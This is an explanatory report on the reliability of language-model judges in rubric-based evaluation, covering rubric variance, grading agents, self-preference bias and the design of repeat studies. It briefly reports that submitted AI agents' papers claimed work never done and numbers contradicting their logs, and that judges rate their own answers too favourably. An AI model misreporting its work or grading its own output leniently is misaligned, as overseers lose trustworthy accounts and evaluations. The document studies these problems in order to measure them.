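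A judge can still change its verdict when the question is yes-or-no. Haldar and Hockenmaier asked their judges whether a summary was consistent with the article it summarized. Krippendorff's alpha between three runs of the same judge was 0.79 for Qwen3-32B, 0.63 for a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 and 0.33 for Llama 3.1 70B. The breadth of the question may explain some of the disagreement, because it covers every claim in the summary, whereas a rubric would split it into separate checks. The newer judges in the exam and coding studies may also be more consistent.

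Haldar and Hockenmaier also report that switching off sampling makes judges agree less with people. Their figures for the summary task support this only when the comparison is with a majority vote of three sampled runs. Qwen3-32B's accuracy, averaged over consistent and inconsistent summaries, was 79.2% without sampling, 79.4% for a typical single run with sampling and 80.6% for the majority vote. On these figures, an evaluator who grades each answer once would lose only 0.2 percentage points of accuracy by switching sampling off.

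Scores on a numerical scale can change in more ways, but some judges give nearly the same score each time. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026) had three models grade 15 essay answers from a mock Thai bar exam, using a scale from 0 to 10 in half points. Each model graded every answer three times at temperature zero, with a different seed (the number that starts the random choices) each time.

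| Judge | Krippendorff's alpha between runs | Average standard deviation of an answer's score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.998 | 0.00 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.945 | 0.25 points |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 0.877 | 0.39 points |

GPT-5.4 Pro's scores for one answer had a standard deviation of 1.16 points. The sample is small, with 15 answers from five candidates.

Coefficients such as alpha also depend on how much the answers differ in quality. When some answers are excellent and others are poor, a shift of half a point barely affects the coefficient. Yagubyan's answers were nearly all good, so ordinary variation of about 0.6 points on a ten-point scale made up 45% of the variance in scores. An evaluator should therefore check the typical change in points as well as the coefficient.

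Consistent scores can hide problems with the scale or the rubric. On the bar exam, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave each of the 15 answers either 3.5 or 7.5. A judge that uses only two grades will often repeat its grades because small differences in its assessment don't change them. A finer scale doesn't guarantee accuracy either, as Tiwari's very consistent judge showed.

The bar exam's grading rules also didn't specify how to grade an answer that reached the right conclusion without citing the decisive section of the law. On three such answers, one examiner gave 1 or 2 points, while the other two gave 6 to 8. The three judges in the table gave 5.5 to 7. When Akarajaradwong and colleagues expanded the panel to 26 models, 22 scored these answers in or near the more generous examiners' range, and none consistently adopted the strict reading. If a judge chooses the same reading every time, running it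 again wouldn't reveal that the rules allow two.

### What happens when verdicts are combined

Changes in individual verdicts partly cancel out when an evaluator averages them. Between Yorke's first two runs, 105 prompts changed outcome, 56 in favour of GPT-4.1 mini and 49 against it, so the overall score moved by only about a point even though a fifth of the outcomes changed.

A one-point change can still matter when competitors are close. GPT-4.1 mini ranked 11th, 7th and 11th in the three runs when scored against Arena-Hard's published results for 27 other models. In Ayyagari's study, Gemini as judge put the same models in its top three and top five in all ten runs, but Sonnet 4.5's top three on Arena-Hard differed in at least half of the comparisons between runs. No model switched between beating the reference and losing to it under any of the four judges.

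A more consistent judge might not make these rankings much more precise, because another set of prompts could also reorder them. Ayyagari found that, with Gemini as the judge, six of the nine pairs of neighbouring models on Arena-Hard were too close to separate. The count would still be six if Gemini's verdicts never varied.

The geometry exam shows how the same verdicts can look stable or unstable at different levels:

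| Result | Same in all four runs |
|---|---|
| One criterion for one student | 97.1% |
| A student's total score | 49.0% |
| Whether the student passed | 94.7% |

A student's total depends on 28 criteria, so it has many chances to change. If verdicts changed independently of each other, about 0.971²⁸, or 44%, of students would get the same verdict on every criterion in all four runs. Most changes in the totals were small. A student's total differed between two runs by an average of 0.58 points out of 40, and the average score across students stayed between 15.09 and 15.18.

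Most of these changes don't affect whether a student passes, because few students score close to the pass mark. The 23 students who passed in some runs and failed in others averaged 19.88, just below the pass mark of 20. For them, admission could have depended on which run the university used. Schaus and Ronval describe the grading as highly repeatable, which is fair for the group as a whole but not for these students.

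All-or-nothing grading is more sensitive to single errors than averaging is. *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark of open scientific problems, notes that one changed verdict can decide the result when every requirement must pass. Suppose an answer meets all 20 of a rubric's criteria, but the judge has an independent 1% chance of rejecting each one. If the criteria have equal weight, the answer's average score has a standard deviation of 0.02. Under all-or-nothing grading, the same answer passes 82% of the time, and two runs disagree 30% of the time.

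## Are grading agents that inspect the work more consistent than single-call judges?

In *Into the Unknown*, AI agents write follow-ups to existing scientific papers and submit them with their code and logs. A grading agent opens those files before it decides. Tools let a judge check facts it would otherwise have to guess from the text, but a grading agent also chooses what to check, and it may choose differently on the next run. In two recent repeat tests, grading agents gave the same verdict every time on 88% to more than 99% of criteria. Neither test included a single-call judge, so it remains unclear which kind of judge is more consistent.

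### How a grading agent works

Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues introduced the approach in *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2024) for evaluating AI agents that develop software, whose work consists of many steps and files. Their judge agreed with human graders more closely than a single-call judge did. This is evidence that it is more accurate, but it doesn't show that it is more consistent.

A typical grading agent works in a loop. The model reads a criterion, calls a tool to open a file or run a program, and reads the output. It then calls another tool or gives a verdict.

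*Continual Learning Exam* (Zhao, Tu and colleagues, 2026) uses such an agent to grade 600 workplace assignments, in which AI agents produce documents and change records in simulated applications. For every criterion, the expert who wrote the task states the expected outcome and the evidence needed to check it. The grading agent, which runs on DeepSeek V4 Flash, looks for that evidence and compares it with the expected outcome. It doesn't have to solve the task itself.

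*Trace2Eval* (Shi, Jie and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 129 tasks reconstructed from people's real requests to coding agents. Its grading separates inspection from judgment. Some agents gather evidence by reading the source code and running the finished program, and a judge then uses that evidence to score the program from 0 to 2 on each of 11 dimensions. The judge can score seven dimensions from source code alone, but the other four, such as whether the code runs and whether the interface works, require a running program.

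### What inspection can catch

One workflow management program in *Trace2Eval* had working server components but only a placeholder user interface. A judge that read the server code might think the program was finished, but anyone who opened it in a browser would find nothing to use. In an online shop, the pages sent requests that didn't match the existing server functions, so the purchase process failed.

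Inspection also exposes false claims. The grading agent in *Into the Unknown* found that 114 of 135 submissions failed the integrity criteria, which test whether the paper honestly describes the work behind it. In 90 submissions the paper didn't match the code, in 85 the reported numbers contradicted the recorded evidence, and in 68 the paper claimed work that the submitting agent had never completed. A judge that saw only the papers would have missed most of these faults.

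An evaluator doesn't always need an agent to supply this evidence. A script could run the program first and include the output in the single-call judge's prompt. An agent is most useful when nobody knows in advance which files or actions will matter, but its choices can also vary most in those cases.

### How tools can raise or lower consistency

Suppose an online shop lists three payment methods, one of which doesn't work. A criterion requires all three to work, so the correct verdict is "not met". Here are three invented judges:

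| Judge | Wrong verdicts | Two runs disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the code and overlooks the fault every time | 100% | 0% |
| Tests one payment method, chosen at random | 67% | 44% |
| Tests all three payment methods | 0% | 0% |

The judge that tests one method is more accurate but less consistent than the judge that only reads the code. Testing all three methods makes it both accurate and consistent. Tools can therefore make a judge more or less consistent, depending on whether it inspects the same decisive evidence each time.

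*Trace2Eval*'s two-stage design suggests a way to find out where the variation comes from. For program i and dimension d, the score from run k is

ĥᵢ,d⁽ᵏ⁾ = J(R_d, eᵢ,d⁽ᵏ⁾)

Here R_d is the scoring guide for the dimension, e is the evidence gathered on that run, and J is the judge. In the main experiments, Shi and colleagues combine the scores from three runs, each with newly gathered evidence. The variance of such scores has two parts:

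total variance = average variance when the evidence stays the same + variance of the average score between sets of evidence

Suppose a grading agent launches a program differently from run to run, so the program starts properly in half the runs and crashes in the other half. If the judge always gives 2 after a proper start and 0 after a crash, all the variance in scores comes from the evidence. Rescoring the same evidence would show no variance, even though the full grading process is inconsistent.

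Shi and colleagues also compared the judge's scores with human ones. The judge agreed with the human reference 93.0% of the time on whether a program was usable at all on a given dimension (a score above 0), compared with 92.9% for the human graders. The judge didn't agree well enough when it started from the scoring guide written for people, so the researchers revised its version over several rounds to specify what evidence it needed and where one score ended and the next began.

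### Four gradings of the same research project

For each of the 15 tasks in *Into the Unknown*, a scientist proposed a follow-up to their own paper in two or three sentences and listed constraints. Claude Opus 5 then drafted a task description and two rubrics, one for integrity and one for the scientist's other requirements. The scientists edited the drafts line by line and made 112 changes in total.

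Some edits corrected requirements that were too narrow. One criterion required the motivation for a new method to come from the literature on machine-learned models of atoms. The scientist broadened it to include physics, chemistry and applied mathematics. Other edits made vague wording precise. One task description defined success as improvement on the "vast majority" of five test functions, and the revised version required improvement on at least four.

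The researchers then tested two grading agents, GPT-6 Astra running in Codex and Claude Opus 5.5 running in Claude Code, on 52 submissions. Codex and Claude Code are harnesses, the software through which a model reads files and runs commands. Each agent graded every submission four times, and the table shows how often all four runs agreed.

| Result | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
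| Rating on one of the scientist's requirements | 89.7% | 94.9% |
| Rating on one integrity criterion | 87.6% | 92.7% |
| Whether the submission passes on integrity | 86.5% | 69.2% |
| Whether it passes on integrity and completeness | 100% | 78.8% |
| Whether it passes on everything | 100% | 98.1% |
| Overall grade | 86.5% | 57.7% |

Opus was more consistent on individual criteria but less consistent on whether a submission passed. This can happen because a submission must meet every criterion to pass. For example, if one judge rejects the same three of 20 criteria on every run and its verdicts vary on two others, the submission always fails. If another judge accepts the same 19 criteria on every run and its verdict varies only on the last, it is more consistent on the criteria, but the submission passes on some runs and fails on others. *Into the Unknown* suggests that this happened because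 Opus's verdicts varied more often on criteria that decide the result.

GPT-6 Astra's two scores of 100% are weak evidence of consistency, because it never passed any of the 52 submissions on both integrity and completeness. A judge that rejected everything without reading it would also score 100%. The 86.5% for integrity is more informative, but strictness could raise that figure too. Both the model and the harness differed in this comparison, so their effects can't be separated.

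The individual ratings may be more consistent on pass or fail than the table suggests. The researchers counted "unresolved" and "not applicable" as separate ratings, so a change between two failing ratings would still count as a disagreement.

The main results use GPT-6 Astra as the judge and combine its four runs, passing a criterion only if at least three runs accept it. This rule makes grading stricter as well as steadier. A criterion that the judge accepts half the time would pass with probability 5/16, or about 31%, compared with 50% for a single run.

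### Checks against the scientists

The researchers also asked the scientists to assess AI-written follow-ups to their own papers. Each scientist read three, without knowing which agent had written them. The researchers split the responses into separate criticisms and compared these with the rubrics and verdicts:

| Question to the scientist | Criticisms | Covered by the rubrics | Agent agreed, where covered |
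|---|---|---|---|
| Did the paper achieve the goal? | 41 | 100% | 100% |
| What are its main weaknesses? | 133 | 94% | 83% |
| Does its quality come near the original's? | 73 | 75% | 64% |

The rubrics worked well for the goals they described and less well for overall quality. One scientist complained that a paper summarized earlier work without showing how it motivated the new method, but the grading agent gave the paper high ratings on two related criteria because it compared its method with several earlier ones. The agent had found the right passages but misjudged the argument, so more inspection wouldn't have helped.

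This test can't show whether the agent was too harsh, because it only checks faults that scientists raised, and a judge that rejected everything would agree with all of them. GPT-6 Astra also wrote some of the submissions it graded in the main study, and it ranked first. The scientists' check included no papers by GPT-6 Astra, so it can't show whether the model favoured its own work.

### When the expected outcome is clear

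Zhao and colleagues had their grading agent assess a fixed set of submissions in three fresh sessions. It gave the same verdict in all three sessions on 553 of 556 criteria (99.5%). If one session differed from the other two on each of the remaining three criteria, any two sessions disagreed on about 0.4% of criteria on average.

The wording of the criteria may explain much of the difference from *Into the Unknown*. In the workplace assignments, each criterion has one expected outcome and specifies the evidence that settles it, so every run starts with similar instructions about what to look for. The research projects include criteria about the quality of an explanation or the use of earlier literature, which leave more to the judge. The models and the work also differ, so comparing the two studies can't isolate the effect of wording.

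On a separate sample of 732 criteria, the agent matched human labels 96.9% of the time, disagreeing on 23. Two grading agents that cost more did about as well, with Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code matching 97.3% of the labels and GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex matching 95.5%. If the agent repeats its verdicts as reliably on this sample, most of its 23 disagreements would recur on a rerun.

*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) found more disagreement between the grading agent and people. The benchmark tests AI assistants on 100 everyday tasks, such as choosing a restaurant from conflicting records. For 90 of the tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol inspects the resulting files or application and grades one criterion per turn. It agreed with human annotators on 250 of 278 decisions (89.9%), with a kappa of 0.75.

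The judge was wrong more often when it failed a criterion than when it passed one. Annotators overturned 16 of its 80 failing verdicts, compared with 12 of its 198 passes. On safety criteria, they overturned 7 of 17 failing verdicts. Because *ShellBench* uses all-or-nothing grading, a single wrong failing verdict can fail an entire task.

When an assistant tried the same task three times, all three attempts passed in 26.5% of cases and at least one passed in 59.9%, so about a third of cases had mixed outcomes. Koc and colleagues note that both the assistant's behaviour and the grading can cause mixed outcomes.

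### Single-call judges on agents' work

A single-call judge can also assess an agent's work if it receives a full record of what the agent did. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, tested 18 models this way. Their benchmark, RuVerBench, contains 2,458 human-labelled verdicts, 1,615 on research reports and 843 on the records of coding agents. The average report has about 7,000 tokens and the average coding record about 49,000.

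They measured balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on criteria that people marked as met and its accuracy on criteria that people marked as not met. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored highest on reports, at 94.7%, and GPT-5.4 scored highest on coding records, at 89.4%. Human graders averaged 94.5% on reports and 90.5% on coding records against the final labels. On this test, the best single-call judges were about as accurate as individual people.

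The judges made some errors even when the text contained all the evidence they needed. In one example, a coding assistant had secret instructions not to reveal passwords or mention that rule. When a user asked for a key, the assistant refused and cited the rule. One criterion required the assistant not to reveal its instructions. The judge marked the criterion as met because the assistant had protected the key, although it had disclosed the rule.

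RuVerBench can't show how much tools would help a judge, because Peng and colleagues excluded criteria that depended on missing outside information or that annotators couldn't decide from the available evidence. Those are the criteria where a judge would most need to open another file or run the program.

Peng and colleagues ran two further experiments on a fifth of the benchmark with six models. In the first, they put several criteria into one call. With four or five criteria per call, every model became less accurate on coding records, often by 10 points or more, but the effect on research reports was small and mixed. In the second, they took a majority vote of repeated verdicts. Accuracy rose more for coding records than for reports, and most of the gain came within three to five votes. Long coding records apparently produce more random errors, which voting can remove. The remaining errors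 are mostly ones the judge repeats.

### What a fair comparison would need

The available figures for the two kinds of judge overlap:

| Study | Judge | Tools | Runs | Same result every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | DeepSeek V4 Flash | yes | 3 | 99.5% |
| *Into the Unknown* | Claude Opus 5.5 | yes | 4 | 92.7% to 94.9% |
| *Into the Unknown* | GPT-6 Astra | yes | 4 | 87.6% to 89.7% |
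| Raghavendra and colleagues | GPT-5 | no | 5 | 91% to 98% |
| Gerek and colleagues | GPT-5.4 | no | 5 | 95.2% |

The judges without tools graded patches to existing software, which are much smaller than a research project. These judges also had five runs, rather than three or four, in which a verdict could change. The table therefore can't show whether adding tools would make any of these judges more or less consistent.

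A fair test would have one model grade the same submissions with the same rubric, several times with tools and several times without. It would also have to keep the number of criteria per call the same. *ShellBench*'s agent considers one criterion at a time, while Gerek and colleagues' judge receives all of them together. *RuVerBench* suggests that this difference alone could change the results.

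Tools might make a grading agent less consistent. GPT-5.4 graded patches less consistently when it reasoned first, and an agent that inspects files makes many more choices before its verdict. Tools could also increase consistency, because a program that crashes on every run gives the agent the same decisive evidence each time. Which effect is larger probably depends on the task.

### When a model also writes the test

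In some evaluations, models create the test situations as well as grade the results. In Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in 2025, an auditor model converses with the model under test, playing the user and simulating tools, and a judge then scores the transcripts. Bloom, another Anthropic tool from that year, takes a description of one behaviour, such as flattering the user, and generates scenarios intended to bring it out. It then runs the scenarios and scores the results.

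A complete rerun of such a pipeline can change the scenario, the tested model's replies and the judge's verdicts. Suppose a model misbehaves in 20% of all the scenarios that the generator might write, and each evaluation uses 100 new ones. Even with a perfect judge, the measured rate has a standard deviation of

√(0.2 × 0.8 / 100) = 0.04

or 4 percentage points. The difference between two evaluations has a standard deviation of about 5.7 points. An evaluator who saw the rate move from 17% to 23% could easily blame the judge for a change that came from the scenarios.

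Models also helped create the tasks in *Into the Unknown* and *ShellBench*, but people reviewed those tasks and then kept them fixed. With Petri or Bloom, an evaluator who wants to separate the sources of variance has to save the transcripts for regrading and the scenarios for rerunning. In Petri, the auditor would also need to send the same messages in each rerun, because it normally adapts them to the replies.

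## How do rubric variance and judge variance combine?

An answer's score can change when it is graded under a new rubric or graded again under the same one. If these two sources of error are independent, their variances add. Averaging repeated judgments under one rubric reduces only the judge's variance, while averaging judgments that each use a new rubric reduces both.

### A model of one score

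The simplest way to show this is to write a score on one task as a sum of five terms:

S = μ + A + R + I + E

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| μ | The average score across all answers and all rubrics the generator might write |
| A (answer) | How far this answer's own average lies above or below μ |
| R (rubric) | How lenient or strict this rubric is towards every answer |
| I (interaction) | How much this rubric favours or penalizes this answer in particular |
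| E (judge noise) | How far this judgment differs from the judge's average for this answer and rubric |

Two emails to the landlord illustrate the difference between R and I. Email 1 is the original and scores 0.7. Email 2 is identical except that it cites the landlord's legal duty instead of the earlier phone call, so it scores 0.5.

Suppose a new rubric replaces the criterion on courteous tone, which both emails meet, with one of equal weight that neither meets. This is a pure rubric effect, because both scores fall by 0.1 and the ranking stays the same. Suppose instead that the new rubric replaces the phone-call criterion with one about the legal duty. Email 1 falls to 0.5 and email 2 rises to 0.7, which reverses the ranking. This is a pure interaction, because the average is still 0.6 and so the new rubric is no stricter overall.

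The quantity to estimate is μ + A, the average score the answer would get over all the rubrics this generator might write. The other three terms are error. An evaluator who averages the scores from n_r rubrics, with n_j judgments under each, is left with the averages of R, I and E. Averaging n independent values divides their variance by n. Each rubric supplies only one value of R and one of I, however often the judge applies it, but every judgment supplies a new value of E. The error variance is therefore

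(σ²_R + σ²_I)/n_r + σ²_E/(n_r n_j)

where each σ² is the variance of the term in its subscript. More judgments per rubric shrink only the last part, while more rubrics shrink the whole expression. NCME's *An Overview of Generalizability Theory*, a set of teaching slides from a US association of testing specialists, uses the same arithmetic for essay exams in which each writing prompt has its own raters.

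### A worked example

The repeat tests by Gerek and colleagues supply realistic inputs. The standard deviation was 0.0200 when the judge repeated its grading under one rubric and 0.0814 between rubrics, after averaging five judgments under each. Those five-judgment averages still contain a little judge noise, which has to come out first:

σ²_R + σ²_I = 0.0814² − 0.0200²/5 ≈ 0.00655

Judge noise adds 0.0200², or 0.0004, to the variance of a single judgment. This is about 6% of the total, because the rubric standard deviation is four times as large and its variance is therefore sixteen times as large. The table applies the formula to four designs and gives the cost of each at the study's median prices, about $0.25 per rubric and half a cent per judgment.

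| Design | Standard deviation of the error | Cost for one answer | Cost for 100 answers sharing the rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rubric, judged once | 0.083 | $0.26 | $0.75 |
| One rubric, judged five times | 0.081 | $0.28 | $2.75 |
| Five rubrics, judged once each | 0.037 | $1.28 | $3.75 |
| Five rubrics, judged five times each | 0.036 | $1.38 | $13.75 |

Four extra judgments under the same rubric reduce the error by about 2%, and even a thousand would leave it at 0.081. Using a different rubric for each of the five judgments more than halves the error. The four extra rubrics cost a dollar in total, which makes a single answer almost five times as expensive to grade but adds only a cent per answer when 100 answers share them.

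These figures are only illustrative for any one patch, because the inputs are standard deviations averaged over 100 tasks and some patches vary much more than others. The example also probably understates the typical variance, because squaring an average standard deviation gives a smaller number than averaging the variances. The comparison between designs depends less on the inputs. If the rubric's standard deviation were only twice the judge's, at 0.08 and 0.04, the first three designs would give standard deviations of 0.089, 0.082 and 0.040.

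The prices also determine how many times to judge under each rubric. For m answers that share their rubrics, the number of judgments that gives the lowest variance for a given budget is

n_j = √( σ²_E c_r / ((σ²_R + σ²_I) m c_j) )

where c_r is the price of a rubric and c_j the price of a judgment. For one answer this gives about 1.7, so judging twice under each rubric is slightly better than judging once, by about 1%. As soon as two answers share the rubrics, one judgment each is the better choice.

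In *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, Kishore (2026) found a similar pattern in simulated ratings of English learners' written requests. The scoring guide stayed fixed, and the prompt wording and the model varied in place of the rubric. Kishore used the generalizability coefficient, the share of variance that reflects real differences between answers when only their relative standing matters. Five runs of one model with one prompt raised it from 0.74 to 0.78. Four calls spread over two prompts and two models raised it to 0.88.

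### When answers share a rubric

Evaluators often want to know which of two answers is better, not what either one scores. If both answers are graded with the same rubric, R is the same in both scores and disappears when one is subtracted from the other. The interaction doesn't disappear, because the rubric may favour one of the answers. The error variance of the difference is

- with a shared set of rubrics: 2σ²_I/n_r + 2σ²_E/(n_r n_j)
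- with separate rubrics for each answer: 2(σ²_R + σ²_I)/n_r + 2σ²_E/(n_r n_j)

The benefit of sharing depends on how the 0.00655 is split between the two terms. The next table shows several hypothetical splits, with one judgment per answer.

| Interaction's share of the 0.00655 | Error in the difference, separate rubrics | Error in the difference, shared rubric |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.118 | 0.028 |
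| 25% | 0.118 | 0.064 |
| 50% | 0.118 | 0.086 |
| 100% | 0.118 | 0.118 |

The interaction between rubric and patch in the coding study can't have been close to zero. A pure rubric effect would have moved the scores of all four patches for a task up or down together, leaving their order unchanged. Instead, Kendall's tau fell from 0.96 between repeated judgments to about 0.74 between rubrics. So even when two patches are graded with the same rubric, a different rubric might reverse their order.

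Sharing a rubric across answers doesn't help when the pass mark is fixed. If an evaluator accepts every patch that scores at least 0.8, a strict rubric can reject a good patch even if every other patch is graded with the same rubric. NCME distinguishes relative error, which affects how answers compare with one another and excludes R, from absolute error, which affects the score itself and includes R. Sharing the same conditions can lower relative error but leaves absolute error unchanged.

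A shared rubric can also make an average look more precise than it is. Suppose an evaluator grades 100 answers to one task under one rubric, and half the 0.00655 is interaction. The interaction and the judge noise largely average out over the 100 answers, but R is the same in every score. The average therefore has an error of about 0.058, while an evaluator who treated the 100 errors as independent would report 0.008.

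Some benchmarks avoid the problem by publishing one fixed rubric per task. Rubric variance then no longer counts as error, provided the evaluator claims only that an answer does well under that rubric. Kishore makes the same point about judge models. A fixed panel of three judges can have a higher coefficient, but only as a measure of how those three judges score. In NCME's essay example, treating the writing prompts as fixed raises the coefficient from 0.74 to 0.88 without changing the data or improving the measurement, because the claim now covers only those prompts.

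### Averaging over many tasks

A benchmark usually has a separate rubric for each task. If the errors are independent across tasks, they partly cancel, as they did in the average AUROC for the coding patches. With one rubric per task and one judgment per answer, the error in a system's average score over T tasks is 0.083/√T, or about 0.008 for 100 tasks. This estimate excludes the variance from the choice of tasks and from the system's own answers.

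The calculation fails if the generator makes the same mistake on every task. A generator that habitually omits difficult requirements raises scores everywhere. Let b be the resulting shift in the average. The typical size of the total error, measured as a root mean square, is then

√(b² + 0.083²/T)

Here is the result for an invented shift of 0.05:

| Tasks | Random error | Shared shift | Total |
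|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.083 | 0.05 | 0.097 |
| 100 | 0.008 | 0.05 | 0.051 |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.050 |

Increasing the number of tasks from 100 to 10,000 barely changes the total. Rewriting the rubrics wouldn't help either. The 0.0814 doesn't include the shift, because it measures only how the generator's rubrics differ from one another.

A scoring shift that affects two systems equally cancels out when an evaluator compares them. But suppose one system often omits dates and the other rarely does. A generator whose rubrics never check for dates will raise the first system's score more than the second's. Adding tasks then makes the evaluator more confident in a comparison that may be wrong.

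Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI systems, warns that reliability statistics can't detect a systematic bias of this kind. Kishore demonstrates this with simulated model ratings that had a built-in preference for longer texts, which the human ratings lacked. The averaged model scores had a generalizability coefficient of 0.93 and correlated at 0.88 with the average human score. Yet for each standard deviation of extra length, they rose 0.23 points more than the human scores on a scale from 0 to 5. Because every model and prompt shared the preference, the statistics counted it as a real difference between answers.

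### All-or-nothing grading

Because one changed verdict can decide an all-or-nothing result, the length of the rubric matters. With 20 criteria and an independent 2% chance that each verdict changes on a rerun, the chance of at least one change is

1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33%

An answer that met every criterion on the first run would therefore fail the second run a third of the time. An answer that missed one criterion would pass the second run only about 1.4% of the time, because that verdict would have to change while the other 19 stayed the same.

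The 2% is an assumption, and measured rates are both lower and higher. In the workplace assignments with clearly stated outcomes, about 0.4% of a grading agent's verdicts differed between two sessions. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) reports that two judgments of the same medical or science criterion disagreed about 5% of the time. The table shows the chance of at least one changed verdict for rubrics of different lengths. Koc and colleagues' all-or-nothing rubrics have 5 to 13 criteria each.

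| Chance that one verdict changes | 5 criteria | 13 criteria | 20 criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 2% | 5% | 8% |
| 2% | 10% | 23% | 33% |
| 5% | 23% | 49% | 64% |

These figures assume that every answer is equally likely to have a changed verdict. In practice, verdicts on unclear answers change more often. If all the changes were in a tenth of the answers, and each verdict on those answers had a 20% chance of changing, the overall rate would still be 2%. But only about 10% of answers would have at least one changed verdict, instead of 33%.

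A new rubric can change an all-or-nothing result even if the judge makes no errors. If a system has an independent 95% chance of meeting each criterion, its expected weighted score is 0.95 whether the rubric has 10 criteria or 20. But its chance of passing, which requires meeting every criterion, is 60% with 10 and 36% with 20, so a generator that writes a longer list will make the system's pass rate look much worse.

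A single type of requirement can have an even larger effect. In the restaurant task from Koc and colleagues, the assistant also had to name the files that settled its choice. Of 846 attempts, 828 chose the right restaurant, but only 220 passed all nine checks. Another 518 failed only because they didn't name the required files. The requirement was fair because the user had asked for the files, but a rubric that omitted it would have raised the pass rate from 26% to 87%. Under a weighted average, those 518 attempts would have kept credit for the checks they passed.

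### When one model does every job

The statistical model so far assumes that errors in the rubric and the verdicts are independent of errors in the answer. That is doubtful when the same AI model produces all three. Suppose an AI model overlooks the need for a date in 20% of tasks when it writes the email, and in 20% when it writes the rubric. If these errors are independent, the rubric catches the missing date in 16% of all tasks and misses it in 4%. If they occur on the same tasks, the rubric never catches it, so every email graded on the date gets full credit for it, although a fifth of all the emails lack one.

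The link between the answer and the verdicts has the most evidence. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested whether judges grade their own answers too favorably. Twelve models wrote answers and judged them, one yes-or-no criterion at a time. For two of the three benchmarks, a program could determine the correct verdict. IFEval has instructions such as "no commas", and each LiveCodeBench criterion is a test that the code should pass.

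They first counted how often a judge wrongly passed criteria that its own answers had failed. They then divided this rate by the corresponding rate for answers from unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference, and 1.5 means that the judge is 50% more likely to overlook a failure of its own. Here are four of the judges, including results for HealthBench, where the reference was a majority vote of five models:

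| Judge | IFEval | LiveCodeBench | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.47 | 20.15 | 1.54 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 1.78 | 0.93 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 1.30 | 0.83 | 1.12 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.12 | 1.34 | 0.71 |

The bias is common but not universal. Some ratios are below 1, and on IFEval only two of the 12 judges had a ratio clearly above 1. GPT-5's ratio of 20 looks extreme partly because it made few errors on other models' code, so the denominator is small. Differences in difficulty also explain some of the ratio. When Pombal and colleagues compared answers of similar difficulty, it was between 7 and 15 in three of four groups and zero in the easiest group.

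A judge can favour its own work unintentionally. A model that misunderstands a programming problem when it writes the code may misunderstand it in the same way when it checks the code. Whether or not it is intended, the bias can be large enough to matter. On HealthBench, after allowing for each judge's general strictness, GPT-5 overrated itself by about 4.6 points out of 100, and the small model Gemma 3 4B overrated itself by almost 11.

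More recent models show the same tendency. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answered 620 questions from practising physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers without knowing who had written them. All eight ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 positions on average. This preference persisted without a rubric. The study's rubric was also very general, listing five qualities such as accuracy and completeness, so the judges had plenty of room to apply their own standards.

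A rubric with outside information may leave less room for the judge's own beliefs. Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, had models answer and grade 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams, using rubrics that GPT-5.6 Sol had extracted from the official exam papers. Lin found no evidence that judges favoured their own model family. Differences between answers explained 95.6% of the variance in scores, differences in the judges' strictness 0.2%, and the interaction between answer and judge 4.3%. On a subset of the questions, removing the criteria but keeping the official answer made no measurable difference. Removing the official answer as well raised scores by 0.074 on a scale from 0 to 1 and made the judges agree much less. The study covers only two model families and few questions, so it can't rule out a small preference. An official answer still gives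 the judge a standard that doesn't depend on its own beliefs, unlike a rubric written from the question alone.

There is less evidence on what happens when the judge also wrote the rubric. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) kept Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge and changed only the rubric generator. The judge matched human preferences 79.2% of the time with its own rubrics, 78.3% with GPT-5's, 77.5% with a small Qwen model's and 75.9% with none. Using its own rubrics did no visible harm, but the judge wasn't grading its own answers. HealthBench doesn't test this combination either, because people wrote its rubrics. None of these experiments measures the combined effect of one model writing the answers, the rubrics and the verdicts.

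Adding other models doesn't necessarily make the errors independent. If k judges' errors have the same variance σ² and an average correlation ρ, the variance of their average is

ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/k

Adding judges to a panel averages out the errors each makes independently, but not the errors they share. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the correlation between the errors of nine models from seven families as they decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation was 0.39, which made the nine judges worth about 2.2 independent ones. All nine gave the wrong label on 51 of 1,000 items, while independent judges would be expected to do so on fewer than one. Rubric grading may produce a different correlation, but at 0.39 even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.6 independent ones.

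## How can an evaluator measure each source of variance?

A small repeat study can measure how much variance comes from the rubric, from its interaction with each answer, and from the judge. Such a study would cost less than $30 at the prices in the coding study by Gerek and colleagues.

### A repeat study

1. Choose about 30 tasks and save four answers to each, ranging from poor to good. These answers stay fixed throughout.
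2. Have the generator write three rubrics per task, in separate runs with identical instructions.
3. Have the judge grade every answer twice under every rubric. Each grading must be a new call, not a stored reply.
4. Save every verdict as well as the total scores.

This takes 90 rubrics and 720 judgments, which would cost about $26 at those prices.

An evaluator needs more than one rubric per task, because a factor that takes only one value in the data has no measurable variance and its effect gets mixed up with others. NCME calls this "the problem of one." The evaluator also needs more than one judgment per answer and rubric. Otherwise, as Stanford AIMS Lab explains, the interaction between answer and rubric can't be told apart from judge noise.

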